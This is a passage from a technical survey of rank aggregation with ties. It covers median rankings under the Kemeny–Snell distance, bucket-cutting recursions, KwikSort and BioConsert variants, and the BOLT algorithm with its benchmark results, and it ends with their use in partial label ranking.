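starting from best(0) = 0. There are 2^(n − 1) ways to cut an order of n items, but the recursion needs a number of steps proportional only to n² when it updates the costs efficiently.

This method minimizes a footrule distance, but the total Kemeny–Snell distance from its result to the ballots is still at most six times the minimum for rankings with ties. Let f be the list of median places. No ranking has a lower total footrule distance to the ballots than f, and no bucket order is closer to f than the method's result. Applying the triangle inequality twice shows that the result has at most three times the minimum total footrule distance. The factor becomes six for the Kemeny–Snell distance because the footrule distance between two rankings with ties is between one and two times their Kemeny–Snell distance.

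Median places discard a lot of information. Mirkin and Fenner's rating scale gives the ballots a | b c d, a b | c d and a b c | d, in which a, b, c and d have median places 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. Both a b | c d and a | b | c | d have the lowest possible cutting cost, 1. The method may therefore return either the median ranking a b | c d, whose total Kemeny–Snell distance is 3, or the full scale a | b | c | d, whose total is 4.

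Romano and colleagues cut a fixed order by the Kemeny–Snell distance itself. They start from the strict order and calculate how much each possible bucket would save. Since only ordered pairs add to the cost in the combined input matrix, a bucket saves the sum, over its pairs, of the entries for the lower item against the upper one. The recursion becomes

best(e) = maximum over s ≤ e of [best(s − 1) + saving(s, e)].

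For the rating scale in the order a, b, c, d, each pair of neighbors has an entry of 1, the pairs (a, c) and (b, d) have −1, and the pair (a, d) has −3. The bucket {a, b} saves 1, {a, b, c} saves 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a bucket of all four items saves −2. The best cut, a b | c d, saves 2 and is the median ranking.

The recursion works for any objective that is a sum over pairs, including the one for optimal bucket orders. In P, tying a with b instead of ranking a first reduces D by 0.6, and any bucket that contains both b and c reduces it by less. Cutting the Kemeny ranking a, b, c therefore gives the optimal bucket order a b | c. But the recursion finds the best cut only for the order it is given, so finding a good order is still the hard part.

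### KwikSort with a third branch

Brancotte and colleagues adapted KwikSort to rankings with ties by adding a bucket for the pivot. Each item goes above the pivot, below it or into its bucket, whichever adds the least to the total distance. They used p = 1, but the same algorithm can be used for the median ranking if it places items using p = 1/2.

On the rating scale, the best choice for each pair of neighbors is a tie, and for every other pair it is the order of the scale. If the pivot is a or d, the algorithm returns the median a b | c d. If the pivot is b, a and c are both tied with it, and the result is a b c | d. Pivot c gives a | b c d. Both of these results have a total distance of 3.5, compared with 3 for the median. The algorithm is fast enough that people usually run it many times and keep the best result.

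### Moving one item at a time

*BioConsert*, which Sarah Cohen-Boulakia and colleagues published in 2011, improves an existing ranking by moving single items. An item can join another bucket or form a new one anywhere in the order. The search makes any move that lowers the total distance and stops when none does. For example, moving c into the last bucket of a b c | d gives a b | c d and lowers the total from 3.5 to 3. The original version uses p = 1.

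The moves are quick to evaluate. If b buckets remain after we take an item out, the item can join any of them or form a new bucket in any of the b + 1 gaps before, between or after them, so it has 2b + 1 possible places. By keeping running sums of the item's entries in the combined input matrix, the algorithm can find the best place in time proportional to n, so one pass over all n items takes time proportional to n².

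A search like this can stop at a ranking that is not the median. Condorcet's 60 voters prefer a to b by a margin of 6, b to c by 24 and c to a by 10. If a is replaced with two items, a1 and a2, that every voter ties, the ranking a1 a2 | b | c overrules the preference for c over a twice, for a total of 20. The median, b | c | a1 a2, overrules the preference for a over b twice, for a total of 12. Moving only a1 to the end of the first ranking lowers its total by 10, but adds 6 for overruling the preference for a over b and 30 for splitting a pair that all 60 voters tie. No other single move lowers the total either, so the search stops at a1 a2 | b | c.

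### BOLT

In November 2026, Romano and colleagues combined these methods in BOLT (Bucket-Order Local search with optimal Tie partitioning), an algorithm for the median ranking with ties. Its starting rankings come from versions of Borda's and Copeland's rules, a Markov chain, a bucket pivot ranking and the ballots themselves. It first improves the order of the items without allowing ties. Then it cuts that order into the best possible buckets, moves single items as BioConsert does, and cuts again, repeating until the total distance stops falling. No step is random, so repeated runs give the same result.

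None of BOLT's components is new, as Romano and colleagues say, but each contributes. On 733 simulated problems with known optima, BOLT found an optimal ranking for 433, compared with 281 without the cutting step and 284 without the local search. The starting rankings matter as much. BOLT found an optimal ranking for 158 problems when it started only from the bucket pivot ranking, and for 405 when it started only from the best ballot.

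An earlier version of BOLT tended to tie too many items. It missed the optimum on 336 problems, and in 331 of them its result had fewer buckets than the optimum. Moving or splitting whole buckets did not fix this. Adding strict rankings to the starting points raised the number of optimal results from 397 to 433, but made the algorithm take about 2.4 times as long.

### Tests against known optima

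Brancotte and colleagues published the first large comparison of algorithms for rankings with ties, using real and synthetic data and an exact solver for reference. They recommend BioConsert for most datasets and KwikSort for very large ones. Their results are for p = 1, so they don't necessarily apply to the median ranking.

Romano and colleagues tested the median ranking itself on two sets of problems for which an integer program had proved the optimum. One set has 83 problems, of which 64 are simulated and most of the rest come from PrefLib and from university and city rankings. The other set is the 733 simulated problems, with 50 to 200 items and 10 or 50 voters. The table shows how often each method found an optimal ranking and its average excess distance per voter, in additional disagreements per 100,000 pairs of items.

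| Method | 83 problems: optimal | Excess | 733 problems: optimal | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 72 | 0.35 | 433 | 3 |
| BioConsert, same starting rankings | 66 | 1.1 | 275 | 6.5 |
| KwikSort with ties, best of 100 runs | 17 | 125 | 9 | 340 |
| Median place, then cutting | 7 | 1,800 | 0 | 2,900 |

In a problem with 100 items, an excess of 340 means about 17 more disagreements per voter than necessary, out of 4,950 pairs. An excess of 3 means about 0.15. Both local searches are therefore close to optimal, and the choice between them matters less than the choice between local search and a simple pivot or median method. BOLT is faster, though, averaging 0.7 seconds with 200 items, compared with 14.7 for BioConsert. Romano and colleagues wrote the code for all four methods, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the median-place method because it minimizes a different distance.

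BOLT finds the optimum more often when voters agree more. The simulated ballots come from a Mallows model with some ties added. When voters order two neighboring items correctly 55 percent of the time, BOLT found the optimum for 99 percent of the problems with 50 items. When they do so only 50.5 percent of the time, it found the optimum for 7 percent of the problems with 100 items. With so little agreement, many rankings are almost equally good, so missing the best one matters little.

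Exact and slower methods are still useful because they can find better rankings. On a PrefLib dataset with 351 items, an integer program found the optimum in 37 minutes, while BOLT returned a slightly worse ranking in less than a second. On 229 ranked universities, the competing search SIgFUR found the optimum in 8,698 seconds, and BOLT came very close in 0.56 seconds. SIgFUR and BOLT are written in different languages, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in running time.

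### Results of a given shape

Sometimes the only median ranking ties every item. At the 2015 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, 201 reviewers marked each of 613 papers as "yes", "maybe", "no answer" or "no". Each reviewer left most papers unanswered, so the reviewers tie most pairs, and every entry of the combined input matrix is positive. The only median ranking therefore puts all 613 papers in a single bucket, which doesn't help assign reviewers.

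BOLT can search for the best ranking with a given number of buckets, given bucket sizes or a strict top k. For the reviewers' bids, Romano and colleagues found the best top-ten list and proved it optimal in 0.03 seconds. Top-k lists are easy to find when n is large and k is small, because each item's total in the matrix nearly decides whether it belongs on the list, and only the few items near the cutoff need a search.

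When the bucket sizes are fixed, moving a single item would change the sizes of two buckets, so BOLT instead swaps two items, or moves an item and passes one item along through each bucket in between. This works less well when voters disagree. In one study, nine people sorted 33 statements into a grid that allowed two in the top category, three in the next and so on. BOLT took 0.25 seconds to find a consensus grid that was slightly worse than the optimum. An integer program found the optimum in about five minutes, which is worth taking for a study of that size.

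### Predicting rankings with ties

Rank aggregation is used in a machine learning task called *partial label ranking*, which predicts how a new case would rank a fixed set of labels, with ties allowed, based on the case's features. For example, a system might predict a user's preferences among certain films. A decision tree groups similar training cases, and an aggregation method combines the rankings in each group into one bucket order, which becomes the prediction. Most systems for this task have used the optimal bucket order.

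In *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025) compared the bucket pivot approach with simpler methods on 17 datasets, changing only the aggregation method and keeping the decision trees the same. Borda's and Copeland's rules rarely produce ties, so they added a threshold to each. Their Borda rule adds up each item's shares and ties items whose sums differ by at most 0.9. Their Copeland rule counts a win only if an item's share is above 0.9, and gives each item half a point when neither item's share is above 0.9.

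Neither rule minimizes a distance, and both can give odd results. In P, the Borda sums are 1.4 for b, 1.2 for a and 0.4 for c, so a threshold of 0.9 ties all three, while a threshold of 0.5 gives the optimal a b | c. Copeland counts two of the three pairs as draws, but its scores of 1.5 for b, 1 for a and 0.5 for c still give the strict ranking b, a, c. This ranking has D = 2.0, which is worse than any result of the bucket pivot algorithm.

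The predictions were nevertheless good. Wang and colleagues randomly deleted 0, 30 or 60 percent of the label positions and measured the tau-x correlation between the predicted and true rankings. The table gives each method's average place among the eight tested, where 1 is best.

| Method | Complete data | 30 percent missing | 60 percent missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket pivot | 1.53 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
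| Borda with a threshold | 2.03 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Copeland with a threshold | 2.68 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Best of the four Markov chains | 4.82 | 4.38 | 4.26 |

With 60 percent of the data missing, Borda did better than the bucket pivot method on 14 of the 17 datasets. This is likely because Borda averages an item's shares against all the others, which evens out the noise from missing data, while a pivot relies on a few comparisons. Borda and Copeland also took about half the training time on most datasets.

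The evidence is weaker than the ranking of methods suggests. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the top-ranked method differed significantly from each of the others. At every level of missing data, it was significantly better than all the Markov chains, but not significantly better than the second- or third-ranked method. They also chose the thresholds for 15 of the datasets by their average performance on those same datasets, which favors the Borda and Copeland rules. For the other two datasets, they predicted the thresholds with a regression. Borda was slightly ahead of the bucket pivot method on the algae dataset but behind it on the film ratings dataset. With complete film ratings, Borda scored 0.401, bucket pivot 0.439 and Copeland 0.265. With the best thresholds, chosen in hindsight, both Borda and Copeland would have scored about 0.44.

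The comparison also left out fast methods for finding the median ranking with ties, such as BOLT. Tau-x is the Kemeny–Snell distance on another scale, so the natural prediction for a group of complete rankings is this median, not their optimal bucket order. Such a method might do better than all the methods in the table, but nobody appears to have tried one on this task.

### Matching the method to the data

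With strict ballots, some median is always a strict ranking, so the fast algorithms for strict rankings are enough. With many tied ballots, local search from several starting rankings is the best choice for the median. For up to a few hundred items, the result is worth passing to an integer program as a starting point, since the program may prove it optimal or improve it.

An integer program is a practical way to find the optimal bucket order for up to about 100 items. For larger problems, an evolution strategy is the most accurate of the fast methods. The plain bucket pivot algorithm is useful when there are too many items to compute even the table of shares in reasonable time. With 10,000 items there are about 50 million pairs, but the algorithm needs only about 156,000 of them on average if no items tie, and fewer if some do. The informed choice of pivot loses this advantage because it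 needs every item's shares.

Borda's rule with a threshold is fast and accurate for many small groups of incomplete rankings, as in prediction, if separate data are available to set the threshold.

In very sparse data, the treatment of unranked items can matter more than the algorithm. In one MovieLens dataset, 6,040 users rated 3,706 films, but half of all pairs of films have at most six users who rated both. Romano and colleagues computed the best top-ten list twice. When they counted only the films each user had rated, *The Godfather* came first. When they treated each user's unrated films as tied for last, the list consisted of the ten films with the most ratings, with *American Beauty* first.
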